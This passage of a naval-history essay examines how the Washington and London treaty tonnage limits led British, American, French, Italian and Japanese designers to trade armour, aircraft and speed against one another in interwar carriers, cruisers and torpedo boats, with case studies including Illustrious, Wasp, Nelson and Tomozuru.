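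The hangar in Illustrious had about 82 per cent of the floor area of the hangar in Enterprise, Yorktown's sister ship. Once British crews began parking aircraft on deck as well, the first armoured carriers operated more than 50, and Illustrious had 57 by the end of 1944. So a good part of the original gap in aircraft numbers came from the British practice of keeping aircraft in the hangar, which developed in the bad weather of the North Atlantic, and not from the armour.

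The armour still made a large air group harder to run. Treller saw heavy spray come over Formidable's low flight deck in the Mediterranean, and reported that an Atlantic storm had swept it with solid water. He thought that American crews, who depended on parking aircraft on deck, would have had to change their whole system. Illustrious also carried only 50,540 gallons of aviation fuel, against 100,000 in Ark Royal. Illustrious's supply came to about 1,400 gallons per aircraft with 36 aboard, but less than 900 with 57.

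The Admiralty had doubts about the small air group before Illustrious was finished. It altered the fourth ship of the class, Indomitable, on the slipway to add a second, half-length hangar. It reduced the armour on her hangar sides from 4.5 inches to 1.5 but kept 3 inches on her flight deck.

### Why the navy came to prefer armour

Before radar, carriers relied on lookouts to spot air attacks. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers ten miles in three minutes. Fighters on deck therefore had almost no time to take off and climb, and those already in the air had little time to find the attackers. During the 1930s the British practised against radio-controlled target aircraft called Queen Bees, and the Americans used a drone that could dive. According to *Were the armoured carriers worthwhile*, these exercises left both navies doubting that fighters could intercept fast bombers in time.

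War games supported this view, because the side whose carriers struck first usually won. Even light damage kept the other side's carriers from replying. A navy could respond by building more carriers, putting more aircraft on each one, or building a carrier that would still work after a hit. Until at least 1936, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, British air officers did not press the Air Ministry for high-performance naval fighters, because they did not think a patrol over a carrier could be effective. If fighters could not protect the ship, carrying 30 more aircraft would do little for its safety, and armour and anti-aircraft guns looked like the better use of the weight.

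Writers who defend the armoured carriers add that Japan was no longer the only likely enemy. Italy's attack on Abyssinia in 1935 raised the prospect of war in the Mediterranean, where land-based bombers could easily reach the carriers.

Richard Worth disputes this in a 2002 essay that accompanies Slade (2000), *Armor Protection on American and British Carriers*. Worth points out that in the mid-1930s the navy was planning for eight fleet carriers and meant to send five of them to the East. He thinks the treaties explain the change better. The limit on each navy's total carrier tonnage was about to lapse, and Britain expected to build more carriers, so it no longer needed to crowd as many aircraft as possible into each. Planners were considering two sizes of air group, and 36 aircraft was the larger. On this account, they chose the small air group first, which left weight that Henderson could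 use for armour.

Henderson worked so quickly, and with so little paperwork, that the order of these decisions is hard to establish. Forbes's letter does not mention a number of aircraft. But if Worth is right, the limit on total fleet tonnage did more to keep armour off the flight deck than the limit on each ship. The armour appeared just as the limit per carrier tightened and the fleet limit ended.

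### The same choice in Washington

The American carrier closest to Illustrious in date and size is Yorktown, laid down in 1934. She displaced about 19,900 tons and had no armour on her flight deck, which was teak planking over steel plate a fifth of an inch thick. The Americans designed the Essex class after the treaties had lapsed, though comparisons often use those ships instead.

American designers calculated that a 1.5-inch armoured flight deck on a ship of Yorktown's size would have added 1,460 tons, plus the weight of heavier supports and a wider hull. Some estimates circulated among the naval staff put the loss of aircraft at up to two thirds of the air group. The armour would have weighed about as much as the British used for 3 inches over a smaller area, but it would have brought less benefit. The hangar deck was the top of the load-bearing hull in American carriers, and everything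 above it was light superstructure, so armour on the flight deck would not have replaced any structural steel.

It would also have left a gap between the flight deck and the armoured belt at the waterline, through which a cruiser's shells could reach the engines. The designers thought they would also need a lower armoured deck. The Bureau of Ordnance, which handled the navy's weapons and armour, eventually recommended 2.5 inches of armour low in the ship, under structure that would set off a bomb's fuse before the bomb reached the armour.

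With an extra 1,460 tons, Yorktown would still have been far below the treaty's 27,000-ton limit for a single carrier. But the Americans were short of tonnage for the fleet as a whole, and they wanted large air groups for massed strikes. Slade reckons that American and British carriers had roughly similar weights of armour. The Americans put theirs where it would keep the ship afloat, as the British had done in Ark Royal.

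Some American officers disagreed. Captain John S. McCain of the carrier Ranger argued that a carrier with unprotected aircraft was like a gun on an open deck with ammunition lying around it, and told the General Board that fighters could not guarantee any carrier's safety. Admiral John Towers, of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, replied that damage to a wooden deck would stay local and leave room to keep flying. Both arguments were reasonable in 1939, and neither side could test them properly. The historians Hone, Friedman and Mandeles point out that the treaties made every design a gamble, because a navy could not build a carrier as an experiment and discard it if it failed.

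The treaty limits made it hard to fit both a large air group and an armoured flight deck on one carrier. Britain and the United States were bound by the same treaties, but for a few years Britain chose the armoured deck while the United States chose the large air group. Each navy's choice depended on what its officers thought a carrier was for and whether they trusted fighters to defend it. The Royal Navy switched from the large air group to the armoured deck between 1934 and 1936, with hardly any change in the size of the ship.

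### A bomb through the armour

Illustrious joined the Mediterranean Fleet in August 1940. Her first captain, Denis Boyd, recalled that for the next few months her radar and fighter pilots were so good that no bomb hit any ship sailing with her. The exercises of the 1930s had led the navy to expect much less. Radar gave the fighters the warning time they had lacked when Henderson chose armour.

On 10 January 1941, German dive-bombers from Sicily attacked Illustrious while she was covering a convoy to Malta. Accounts differ on whether six or eight bombs hit her, but they agree that only one struck the armoured part of the flight deck. That bomb went through the armour and exploded in the hangar, starting a fire among the aircraft and, as Boyd said in a radio broadcast, killing all but one of the men there. Three others fell in the after lift well, outside the armoured hangar. Her steering gear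 was wrecked, so the crew steered with her engines and reached Malta eight hours later, after more attacks. She then sailed to Norfolk, Virginia, for permanent repairs and did not leave until 28 November.

The naval architect and historian D.K. Brown wrote that "the armoured hangar, provided at such great expense, proved of no value" that day. Boyd was less severe. He told Payne that without the armour the bomb would probably have exploded in the engine room, which could have been disastrous. In July 1941 the US Navy's Bureau of Ships judged that an Essex-class carrier with no deck armour would probably have survived the same hits, though a bomb that got through her hangar deck could have done severe damage below. On any of these views, the armour had failed to keep the bomb out of the hangar, which was the job Henderson gave it.

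The reason was the size of the bomb. Boyd recalled that when he asked in 1935 what a carrier would have to withstand, the Royal Air Force assured the navy that it was unlikely to meet a bomb larger than 500 pounds in the next ten years. The navy was also planning a 500-pound armour-piercing bomb for its own new dive-bomber, the Skua. Forbes's 3-inch deck was supposed to stop such a bomb dropped from 7,000 feet. The Germans used 500-kilogram (about 1,100-pound) bombs, and *Were the armoured carriers worthwhile* cites reports that some weighed 2,200 pounds. Boyd admitted to Payne that the planners had been "well off the mark", since the enemy never used so small a bomb.

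The Americans foresaw heavier bombs sooner, since their own were about to double or quadruple in weight. By 1941 their Bureau of Ordnance estimated that stopping a 500-pound bomb dropped from 10,000 feet would take 1.9 inches of armour, and that a 1,000-pound armour-piercing bomb could get through 2.88 inches. On these figures, a 3-inch deck still had some chance of keeping such bombs out. Dive-bomber pilots often released lower to be sure of hitting, which gave the bomb less speed, and carrying a heavier bomb shortened the aircraft's range.

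A thicker deck would have been the obvious safeguard, and Treller recommended one for carriers that had to fight in narrow seas without fighters from land. But each extra inch over the hangar would have added about 520 tons, high in a ship already at the treaty limit of 23,000 tons. Here the treaty did restrict protection, because Forbes could have thickened the deck only by giving up something else, and he had little margin for error about bombs.

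Worth counts only fifteen bomb hits on Allied carriers in the Mediterranean during the war. The armoured flight decks kept out one of them, a light anti-personnel bomb that an Italian fighter dropped on Victorious. Worth argues that the small air groups did more harm than the armour did good. A bigger fighter patrol would have protected the escorts and the convoy as well as the carrier, and it could have stopped torpedo aircraft, which deck armour could not. When Illustrious attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto in November 1940, about twenty aircraft put three battleships out of action, and Worth asks how much more a larger air group might have done. His argument assumes that Britain could have obtained more aircraft. Slade notes that the RAF gave naval aviation few resources, and the carriers had few fighters, most of them old.

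### Okinawa, and after the treaties

The armour did better in 1945, during the battle for Okinawa, when Japanese kamikaze pilots crashed their aircraft into Allied ships. Nobody had planned for this kind of attack, but the aircraft hit a deck more slowly than a falling armour-piercing bomb and were less likely to go through it.

The Bureau of Ships' *USS Franklin CV-13 War Damage Report No. 56* (1946) describes attacks on two of the British ships, Victorious and Formidable. Three kamikazes attacked Victorious. Two bounced off the flight deck and went over the side, and a bomb from the third exploded where the 3-inch armour met the 1.5-inch steel. The armour bent slightly, while the thinner steel tore open over about 25 square feet. On Formidable, one bomb pushed the armour down by as much as 15 inches, made a hole of 2 square feet and sent three fragments into a boiler room. A second bomb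 only dented the deck. The Bureau records that Formidable was fully operational again within about five hours.

The Essex-class carrier Franklin shows how differently a ship with an unarmoured flight deck could fare. On 19 March 1945 two bombs exploded in her hangar while 31 fuelled and armed aircraft stood on the flight deck above. Fires and her own exploding bombs and rockets killed more than 700 men. Her armoured hangar deck protected the engines and hull, as its designers had intended, and she got home but never fought again.

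Admiral Sir Philip Vian, who commanded the British carriers, believed that without armoured decks his force would have shrunk to "negligible proportions", but the Royal Navy's own survey, as Worth reports it, found only one kamikaze hit in which the armour had been essential. The others were glancing blows that an ordinary deck would probably have withstood. The Americans also faced far heavier attacks. Their fifteen fast carriers destroyed 1,908 Japanese aircraft in the campaign and the four British carriers destroyed 75, yet kamikazes damaged four carriers in each force. Worth takes this to suggest that the British escaped worse damage because fewer attackers came, though the numbers of aircraft destroyed also reflect how many fighters each side had.

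One American task group off Okinawa had 280 aircraft on two Essex-class carriers and two light carriers, which together displaced about 75,000 tons. A British group of four armoured carriers displaced 93,000 tons and had about 235 aircraft. Even with aircraft parked on deck, the British ships carried about a third fewer aircraft per ton (roughly 2.5 per thousand tons, against 3.7 for the American ships).

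The design also had a weakness that nobody had foreseen. The hangar was inside the main structure of the hull and left a large hollow in it, and Slade argues that shocks and fires could twist the hull permanently. On 6 April 1945 a kamikaze missed Illustrious and its bomb exploded in the water nearby. Divers later found split plating and cracked frames, and she went home restricted to 19 knots. Slade attributes the early scrapping of Illustrious and Formidable to damage of this kind, although Britain also lacked the money and men to keep all its carriers after the war.

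By then the treaties no longer limited anyone, and both navies reconsidered flight-deck armour. The Americans had studied deck armour on a 27,000-ton carrier and found that protection against even a 250-pound bomb might cut its rated capacity from 110 aircraft to 60. The Midway class, at 45,000 tons, had an armoured flight deck, an armoured hangar deck and a large air group. The Bureau of Ships credits the British experience for the flight-deck armour. Slade calls this largely a myth and says the weight became available when the designers gave up a battery of 8-inch guns. The British, equally free to build bigger, eventually left flight-deck armour out of the Malta class, the last fleet carriers they planned during the war.

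## What cruisers and smaller carriers gave up

Ark Royal was 5,000 tons below the legal maximum for a carrier because Britain preferred a smaller ship. The American carriers Ranger and Wasp were more than 7,000 tons smaller than Ark Royal, and the treaty had much more to do with their size because it limited each navy's total carrier tonnage.

### Carriers cut from a fixed total

Lexington and Saratoga, both converted from battlecruisers, took up 66,000 of the 135,000 tons the United States was allowed for carriers. With the remaining 69,000, the navy could build three ships of 23,000 tons, four of 17,250 or five of 13,800. War games at the Naval War College suggested that a war would use up carriers and aircraft quickly, and five small ships would carry the most aircraft in total. According to Scot MacDonald's 1962 history of the early carriers in *Naval Aviation News*, Rear Admiral William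 Moffett drew the same conclusion from British and Japanese experience. In 1927 the General Board asked for one 13,800-ton carrier a year for five years, but Congress authorised only the first, Ranger.

Ranger operated about 75 aircraft, roughly as many as Lexington, on less than half the tonnage. She had very little armour. According to Navypedia, she had 2-inch plating around the stowage for aircraft weapons and no underwater protection. Money was also short. The lowest shipyard bid was about $2.16 million too high, and the navy's technical bureaus took an extra sixty days to find things to leave out. They dropped the catapults and torpedoes, simplified the fire control and reduced the ammunition stowage. The Bureau of Aeronautics urged them not to touch the arresting gear, lifts or aviation fuel supply. MacDonald's list of cuts includes no armour, probably because there was so little to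 remove. Alvey (2023), in *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact?*, blames both the treaty and the budget for Ranger's weak protection and modest speed.

The navy knew what she lacked before the builders laid her keel. A memorandum of May 1931 in the Bureau of Aeronautics' files suggested that the next carriers should be about three knots faster, with more subdivision below the waterline against torpedoes and a protective deck over the machinery, magazines and aircraft fuel tanks. Yorktown and Enterprise had room for such things because they displaced 19,800 tons each. That left

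69,000 − 14,500 − (2 × 19,800) = 14,900 tons

for any further carrier. (Ranger had come out 700 tons heavier than planned, and the excess came off what remained for later ships.) Wasp, designed in 1934 and 1935, used 14,700.

The General Board had decided before Ranger was launched that an effective carrier needed at least 20,000 tons, so Wasp's 14,700 was not a size the navy preferred. But the navy wanted her to carry a large air group, so her designers gave her much less powerful engines than Yorktown's and almost no armour except around the steering gear. Alvey rates her no faster and no better protected than Ranger. American designers had added protection when they had nearly 20,000 tons to work with, and within a couple of years they took it out for a ship of 14,700. This is more direct evidence than Ark Royal that a tonnage limit can lead designers to give up protection. They could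 have kept some of the armour by carrying fewer aircraft, as the British did in Illustrious, though a smaller air group would not by itself have made the hull wide enough for a full torpedo defence.

### How Wasp was lost

On 15 September 1942 Wasp was refuelling and rearming aircraft southeast of the Solomon Islands. At 14:45 two torpedoes from the Japanese submarine I-19 hit her starboard side, well forward. According to the U.S. Navy's official report on her loss, *U.S.S. WASP (CV7)*, the first burst aviation fuel tanks and the second flooded the bomb magazines. The shock also dropped four aircraft from the hangar roof onto others parked below, and the spilled fuel caught fire. Soon fuel was burning in the hangar, on the decks underneath and on the sea around the bow, and three large vapour explosions followed within about 25 minutes. Captain Forrest Sherman ordered the crew to abandon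 ship at 15:20. The attack killed 193 men.

Wasp's hull had held up well. The crew had reduced the list from 11 degrees to 4 by moving oil across the ship and flooding two empty tanks, and most of the machinery still worked. That evening an American destroyer hit her with three more torpedoes to scuttle her, and she stayed afloat for most of an hour. The investigators concluded that she would have survived I-19's attack without the fires. Her designers had given her many small compartments and a layer of liquid inside the hull plating instead of a full torpedo defence. The investigators credited that layer with limiting the list and helping to keep the bombs in the magazine from exploding when a torpedo went off right beside them.

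Wasp's small size mattered most at the fuel tanks, which had too little protection from torpedoes. In its large new carriers, the navy was moving the tanks inside the main armour and behind a full set of protective layers, but the investigators accepted that no designer could fit such a system into a 14,700-ton ship.

The loss of water for firefighting had less to do with tonnage. The torpedoes had broken the forward loop of the fire main, the pipe that supplied the hoses, and water ran out through the break instead of reaching the hangar. The valves that could have isolated the loop were in the forward engine room. Men stayed at their posts there until the captain abandoned the ship, but it seems nobody told them to close the valves. A year later a heavy bomb broke the fire main of the cruiser Savannah, a smaller ship than Wasp. Her crew shut off the damaged part and had full pressure at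 several hoses in about six minutes, though they did not have to fight an aviation fuel fire.

Many of the remedies were light, too. The navy decided to fill the spaces around the fuel tanks with inert gas, run the fuel pipes inside a second pipe and remove ventilation pipes that could spread vapour through a ship. It expected such changes to make even its light carriers, which were smaller than Wasp, much more resistant to fuel fires, but admitted that a well-placed torpedo would still burst their tanks.

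Lexington was more than twice as big as Wasp, yet she had been lost four months earlier in much the same way, with her hull still sound and fuel vapour exploding inside it. Her sister Saratoga survived a submarine's torpedo about two weeks before Wasp was hit, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, but that was a single hit and it put her out of action for months. The battleship North Carolina survived a hit from another of I-19's torpedoes. She weighed 45,280 tons at the time, according to the U.S. Navy report on her damage, and she did not have a hangar full of fuelled aircraft. It seems fair to blame Wasp's small size for the burst tanks, but only partly for the loss of the ship.

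The navy was willing to send thinly protected carriers into battle. Alvey disputes the common claim by later historians that it thought Ranger unfit for the Pacific. President Roosevelt and Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet, exaggerated her faults when they wanted to refuse British requests for her, but their internal papers show that they would have sent her to fight Japan if necessary. In December 1943 King approved a refit that would have added blisters, bulges along the hull that give some protection against torpedoes. The Bureau of Ships objected that the work would delay new Essex-class carriers, and the navy never carried out the full refit. By then no treaty prevented the work, but shipyard space was scarce.

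### Cruisers with speed and guns fixed first

No treaty limited the number of cruisers until 1930, so, unlike with carriers, a navy had no reason to build small ones to save tonnage for others. The leading navies all chose fast ships close to the 10,000-ton limit, with 8-inch guns, the largest permitted.

In November 1923 American designers sketched a cruiser with twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots. The plan, which the Naval History and Heritage Command catalogues as *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"*, has no armour except light plating on the conning tower, from which officers controlled the ship in battle. The design was still too heavy and too expensive. By January 1925 the designers were trying the same guns with slightly less speed and some light armour, in a plan the Command catalogues as *Light Cruiser ... Design # 5*. Pensacola, the cruiser the navy eventually built, had an armour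 belt 2.5 to 4 inches thick, but only ten guns and a speed of 32.5 knots.

French designers gave up armour for speed in the cruiser Duquesne. They wanted the ship to be faster than any likely opponent, and gave it engines of 120,000 horsepower. Its armour weighed 430 tons, according to Navypedia, or about 4 per cent of the ship's weight. *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005) describes the French and Italian ships of the period as "interceptor" cruisers, which sacrificed range and much else for speed and armament.

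Cruisers needed much of their engine power for the last few knots of speed. In January 1931 the Otago Daily Times' *Britain's New Cruisers* repeated an example from the naval yearbook Brassey's Annual, of a foreign cruiser that needed 61,000 horsepower for about 30 knots and 110,000 for 32.75. Duquesne could likewise make 30 knots on half her power. At about 50 horsepower per ton of machinery, which is roughly right for the 1920s, the yearbook's cruiser needed nearly 1,000 tons of extra machinery for the final 2.75 knots, more than twice the weight of all Duquesne's armour.

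Sir William Berry, who had been the Admiralty's chief designer before Johns, wrote in the same yearbook that one well-placed salvo of 8-inch shells would put a British treaty cruiser out of action. He thought any further ships of the type should be slower. An unnamed authority replied in the press that speed was the deciding factor because these cruisers existed to protect trade routes, and that the cruisers Britain lost in the First World War had been heavily armoured.

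Sailors called the early treaty cruisers "tinclads". The U.S. Naval Institute (1939) published a defence of them, which pointed out that their armour was not so different from that of the British Hawkins class, cruisers of similar tonnage that Britain designed during the First World War, before there was any treaty. So we can't assume that a navy free of the limit would have built well-armoured cruisers in the 1920s. It might have built bigger cruisers with the same priorities.

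### How the armour came back

Later cruisers under the same 10,000-ton limit had much thicker armour. The table gives the greatest thickness over the ship's main spaces. Standard references differ slightly on some of these figures.

| Ship | Laid down | Standard displacement, tons | Speed, knots | Side armour, inches | Deck armour, inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent (Britain) | 1924 | about 9,850 | 31.5 | 1; about 4 beside magazines | 1.4 |
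| Duquesne (France) | 1924 | 10,000 | 33.7 | 1.2, around magazines only | 0.9 |
| Trento (Italy) | 1925 | about 10,350 | 35 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Pensacola (US) | 1926 | 9,100 | 32.5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Zara (Italy) | 1929 | about 11,700 | 32 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Algérie (France) | 1931 | about 10,000 | 31 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Wichita (US) | 1935 | about 10,600 | 33 | 6.4 | 2.25 |

Some of the improvement came from tonnage the first designers were allowed but had not used. According to *Show new cruisers well protected*, an American newspaper report from the early 1930s, each of the first eight American treaty cruisers came out about 1,000 tons under the limit. Their designers had left a large margin because they were afraid of going over 10,000 tons. The navy had also paid bonuses to builders who saved weight, and the builders had used light metals and more welding than usual. The ships were complete by the time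 anyone knew their true tonnage, and the navy could not put the unused 8,000 tons or so into more ships of the type because the 1930 treaty limited it to eighteen 8-inch cruisers.

Designers left out armour that the legal limit allowed because they were unsure how much the finished ships would weigh. With more experience they could cut the weight margin, and each new group of American cruisers had thicker armour and more anti-aircraft guns than the one before. According to the report, the later ships' deck armour was thick enough to stop an 8-inch shell over a range of distances.

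Algérie is the best example of a designer getting more out of the same tonnage. She displaced about as much as Duquesne and had the same eight 8-inch guns, but her engines produced 84,000 horsepower instead of 120,000. At 50 horsepower to the ton, the reduction in power alone would have saved some 700 tons, with a loss of 2.7 knots. Engines were also getting lighter for their power as boilers worked at higher pressures. Builders saved more weight by welding, and stronger steel let them use thinner plates for the same load. The French had added armour gradually from one design to the next. Weapons and Warfare describes Duquesne and her sister as virtually unprotected, while Suffren, the next design, already had a 2-inch belt over her machinery.

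Zara is a weaker example, because she was about 1,700 tons, or 17 per cent, over the limit, which was four times the weight of Duquesne's armour. Accepting a lower speed than Trento's helped, but the Italians still could not have built Zara as she was at 10,000 tons. The excess was small enough for Italy to hide by reporting a false draught. Japan's heavy cruisers were overweight too.

Even in the navies that kept closer to the treaties, the best-armoured cruisers tended to be slightly over the 10,000-ton limit. Wichita exceeded it by about 600 tons. She was also some 1,500 tons heavier than Pensacola, so a good deal of her thicker armour came from extra weight, not better engineering. The British added a 4.5-inch belt to Kent in the late 1930s, which probably brought her standard displacement to around 10,600 tons. If the inspectors of the time had been able to weigh ships accurately, cruisers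 would have recovered less of their protection or given up more speed for it.

### Shells, bombs and torpedoes

It is possible to object that the treaties reduced the need for armour as well as the room for it. They limited guns along with tonnage, so the designer of a cruiser knew that no other new cruiser could fire anything larger than an 8-inch shell. (A battleship could, but a cruiser was fast enough to run from one.)

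The treaty's limit on gun size was a real help to designers choosing armour. At short range shells fly almost flat and hit the side of a ship, and at long range they fall steeply onto the deck. A designer who knows the enemy's gun can work out the range beyond which the belt will keep its shells out, and the longer range at which they begin to come through the deck. Naval officers called the area between these two ranges the immune zone. Thicker armour widens it, and the armour of Algérie and Wichita was worth having partly because the treaty stopped rivals from responding with a 10-inch gun.

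The treaty's limit on guns left cruisers more vulnerable in the 1920s. Most cruisers that fought in the First World War had 6-inch guns or smaller, which fired shells of about 100 pounds or less. Once the treaty allowed 8-inch guns, which fired shells of about 250 pounds, every major navy wanted them. The first treaty cruisers therefore faced heavier shells than most of their predecessors had, with armour that could not stop them.

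The treaties did not limit bombs or torpedoes. Bombs doubled in size between the design of Illustrious and her first serious battle, and torpedoes also became more powerful. Extra armour plate did little against torpedoes, because underwater protection depends mainly on width. Ark Royal's protective layers were more than 13 feet deep on each side. Duquesne was 62 feet wide, so the same layers would have left her about 36 feet for engines and boilers. According to Navypedia, she had practically no underwater protection beyond some thickened bulkheads beside the machinery.

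The later cruisers had the same weakness. New Orleans was one of the American cruisers with decks meant to stop 8-inch shells. In November 1942 a Japanese torpedo struck her beside a magazine full of bombs. Unlike Wasp's bomb magazines, this one had no layer of liquid between it and the sea, and the explosion blew off the cruiser's bow.

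## Weight and ships the treaties did not count

Standard displacement, the treaties' measure of tonnage, left out some of the weight a warship carried into battle, including fuel oil. A layer of fuel oil beside New Orleans's magazine might have saved her bow, and the oil would not have counted towards her treaty tonnage. The treaties also let existing ships grow by up to 3,000 tons for certain kinds of protection, and they did not count some small ships at all. Designers used all three exclusions, with very different effects on the ships' safety.

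### Water in the side tanks

The Washington Treaty, as printed in the 1922 volume of *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, excluded only fuel and reserve feed water (spare fresh water for the boilers) from standard displacement. Both are heavy, and both can help protect a ship from torpedoes if the designer puts them in tanks along its side, behind an empty compartment, as in Ark Royal. The liquid slows the fragments and, because it hardly compresses, spreads the force of the explosion over the whole bulkhead behind it.

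Britain used water in this way in Nelson and Rodney, the two battleships the treaty allowed it to build during the ten-year pause. According to Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson*, these were the first warships whose designers worked under a hard limit on displacement. They saved weight with stronger steel, aluminium fittings and a deck of Douglas fir instead of teak. Below the waterline they put an empty space along each side and a second space behind it for water, and they designed the system to withstand a 750-pound charge. Flooding the inner spaces added 2,870 tons, nearly twice the weight of the armour on Illustrious's flight deck. The ship then sat 23 inches deeper in the water, which slowed her by about a third of a knot.

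The British argued that this water did not count because it was not part of the ship's standard load. They tried to hide the practice from the other powers, but most of them worked it out. The secrecy suggests that the Admiralty knew its argument was weak. The treaty exempted fuel and reserve feed water, and water in a protective tank is neither. The negotiators of 1930 explicitly excluded ballast water from the definition of a submarine's tonnage, as the text on NavWeaps shows, but they kept the 1922 wording for surface ships.

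Nelson and Rodney met the 35,000-ton limit only because the water did not count. Navypedia's *Nelson battleships* gives standard displacements of 33,313 tons for Nelson and 33,730 for Rodney, or 36,183 and 36,600 tons with the water. The designers had saved so much weight elsewhere that roughly half the water would have fitted under the limit even if it had counted. If the British had read the treaty as including the water, the designers would have had to save another 1,200 to 1,600 tons per ship.

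Leaving out the weight of fuel oil was easier to justify legally, because the treaty named it. But the ship burned the oil during the voyage, so the crew had to let seawater into the empty tanks or lose the protection. Either liquid also needed strong steel around it, and the steel did count. On the Italian Littorio-class battleships, the steel was not good enough. Their designers filled the lower corner of the hull with liquid and ran an air-filled cylinder through the middle, expecting it to collapse in an explosion and absorb the energy. Naval Gazing's *Underwater Protection Part 2* explains that a riveted joint at the bottom of the bulkhead tended to give way first, and the ships flooded badly.

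### Three thousand tons for old ships

The second exclusion covered existing ships. The powers had agreed to stop most battleship building, so they would have to keep ships designed without heavy bombs or the latest torpedoes in mind. The treaty therefore allowed each navy to rebuild its retained capital ships and carriers, but only to defend them against air and submarine attack. A navy could add bulges or blisters to the hull, or deck protection against bombs, as long as this raised the ship's displacement by no more than 3,000 tons. For a battlecruiser of Japan's Kongo class, which the treaty rated at 27,500 tons, that allowed an increase of 11 per cent.

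The drafters forbade changes to the side armour and to the calibre, number or general mounting of the main guns, to keep navies from using the allowance for fighting power. They made exceptions for France and Italy, which could thicken their armour and fit guns of up to 16 inches within the same weight allowance, and for the British battlecruiser Renown, whose armour the navy was already altering.

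The clause seems to have worked as its drafters intended in older ships. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* says the Japanese rebuilt three of the Kongo class with protection nearly to battleship standard. The ships became slower, and in June 1931 the navy reclassified them as battleships. Japan had given up speed for protection, the reverse of what the French had done in Duquesne. With the guns and side armour frozen, it had few other uses for the weight.

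Even here, defence and fighting power were not entirely separate. A thicker deck keeps out both bombs and shells falling at long range, so the treaty could not let navies armour their decks against aircraft without also letting them make their battleships better at fighting other battleships.

The weight of the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga is much harder to justify. The Americans converted them from two half-built battlecruisers, as Article IX allowed, but could not get them down to its limit of 33,000 tons each, and the finished ships displaced about 36,000. The navy's ship lists put them at 33,000 tons, with a note that this excluded the weight the treaty allowed for defence against air and submarine attack.

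The American reading has some merit, but the treaty's wording mostly counts against it. The clause does mention carriers as well as capital ships, and the two hulls were at least partly built when the treaty was signed. But the clause applies to "retained" ships and "existing tonnage", and these hulls were not on any list of ships to be retained. They escaped scrapping only because of Article IX, which set a limit of 33,000 tons for exactly this kind of conversion. The negotiators could easily have written 36,000 there if they had meant it.

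It is also hard to tell what protection the extra 3,000 tons added. Both ships had an armour belt and layers of torpedo protection, but most of this came from the battlecruiser design. They also had eight 8-inch guns, a large air group and engines of 180,000 horsepower. When a designer is planning the whole ship at once, exempting 3,000 tons of armour and bulkheads frees 3,000 tons for anything else on board. (Anyone who exempted safety work from a cap on AI compute would face the same difficulty.) The Kongo refits were different because the rest of each ship already existed and the treaty forbade the navy to change most of it.

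The allowance had an effect on later carriers too. The 66,000 tons that *Carrier Evolution IV*, a history of the early American carriers, gives for the pair's share of the American total is the lower figure. At their real weight they would have used 72,000. After Ranger and the two ships of the Yorktown class, the Americans would then have had

135,000 − 72,000 − 14,500 − (2 × 19,800) = 8,900 tons

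left, which was not enough for Wasp. So 6,000 tons that the navy had exempted in the name of protection helped it to build a carrier with almost no armour. In the case of Lexington and Saratoga, the allowance mainly bought a looser limit.

### A carrier too small to count

The Washington Treaty's exemption for carriers of 10,000 tons or less mattered most to Japan, because Akagi and Kaga had already taken up about two thirds of its 81,000-ton carrier allowance. In November 1929 a yard in Yokohama laid down Ryujo, a carrier of about 7,900 tons that Japan could build without using any of that allowance.

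The designers reached that weight by making the hull light and leaving out armour, apart from some protective plating beside the machinery and magazines. The original plan had one hangar for 24 aircraft. History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)* reports that the navy decided this was too few to be useful and had a second hangar added on top of the first, without making the ship longer or wider. The second hangar gave her room for 48 aircraft, though she could operate only 37 at a time, and made her top-heavy.

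Japan's navy kept Ryujo small, and accepted a weak hull, so that she would be exempt from the treaty limit on carrier tonnage. The London Treaty ended that exemption in April 1930, five months after work on her began and a year before her launch. Ryujo then counted toward the limit, and Japan finished no other carrier of her type.

Ryujo entered service in May 1933 and was back in the dockyard a year later. Between 1934 and 1936, according to Navypedia, the navy widened her with bulges and added 1,200 tons of ballast. It also replaced two of her six twin gun mountings with light anti-aircraft guns, which took about 60 tons off the upper part of the ship. Afterwards her standard displacement was about 10,400 tons. According to Navypedia, it had probably been close to 10,000 tons from the start. But that is also roughly what she weighed with part of her fuel on board, so the navy may have exceeded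 its declared figure by less than the 10,000 tons implies. Either way, once she was reasonably stable with two hangars, she was too heavy for the exemption she was built under.

### How Tomozuru capsized

The 1930 treaty limited destroyer tonnage for the first time and allowed Japan a total of 105,500 tons. Article 8 exempted two groups of small warships. The first was all surface warships of 600 tons or less. The second was surface warships of up to 2,000 tons that carried no torpedoes, could not exceed 20 knots, and had no more than four guns above 3 inches and none above 6.1 inches. A navy had little to gain by overloading a slow gunboat without torpedoes. The 600-ton exemption had no such conditions, so a designer could give a ship as many weapons as it could carry, and perhaps overload it.

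Japan had planned a 1,000-ton destroyer but could not fit it under its treaty limit on total tonnage. The navy instead ordered a class of torpedo boats under 600 tons to do the work of a small destroyer, according to Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, an engineer's account of the accident. They were to reach 30 knots, steam 3,000 miles at 14 knots, and carry three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. The weapons made up more than a fifth of the displacement. The designers used light alloys and welding, and cut weight from the engines wherever they could, but removing weight low in the hull made the ship even more top-heavy.

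The builders should have weighed materials and equipment during construction. They checked the weight of the first boat, Chidori, only after her launch, and found that she was 30 tons too heavy and that her centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. On her trials in the autumn of 1933, Chidori rolled more than 30 degrees when she turned at 28 knots with only 15 degrees of rudder. The navy cancelled the sharper turns and added bulges, and she then passed the full test with a roll of 20 degrees. She also did well in two days of high-speed running and in a strong wind.

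Tomozuru, the third boat, had the same bulges. Sixteen days after she was completed, she left Sasebo in the early hours of 12 March 1934 for a practice attack with Chidori and another boat. The weather worsened, and the commander stopped the exercise at 3:25. On the way back, waves came at her from behind at an angle, in time with her natural roll. Her signal lamp went out at 4:12. Searchers found her that afternoon, upside down but afloat, and towed her into dock. Thirteen of the crew survived and 100 died, including the captain.

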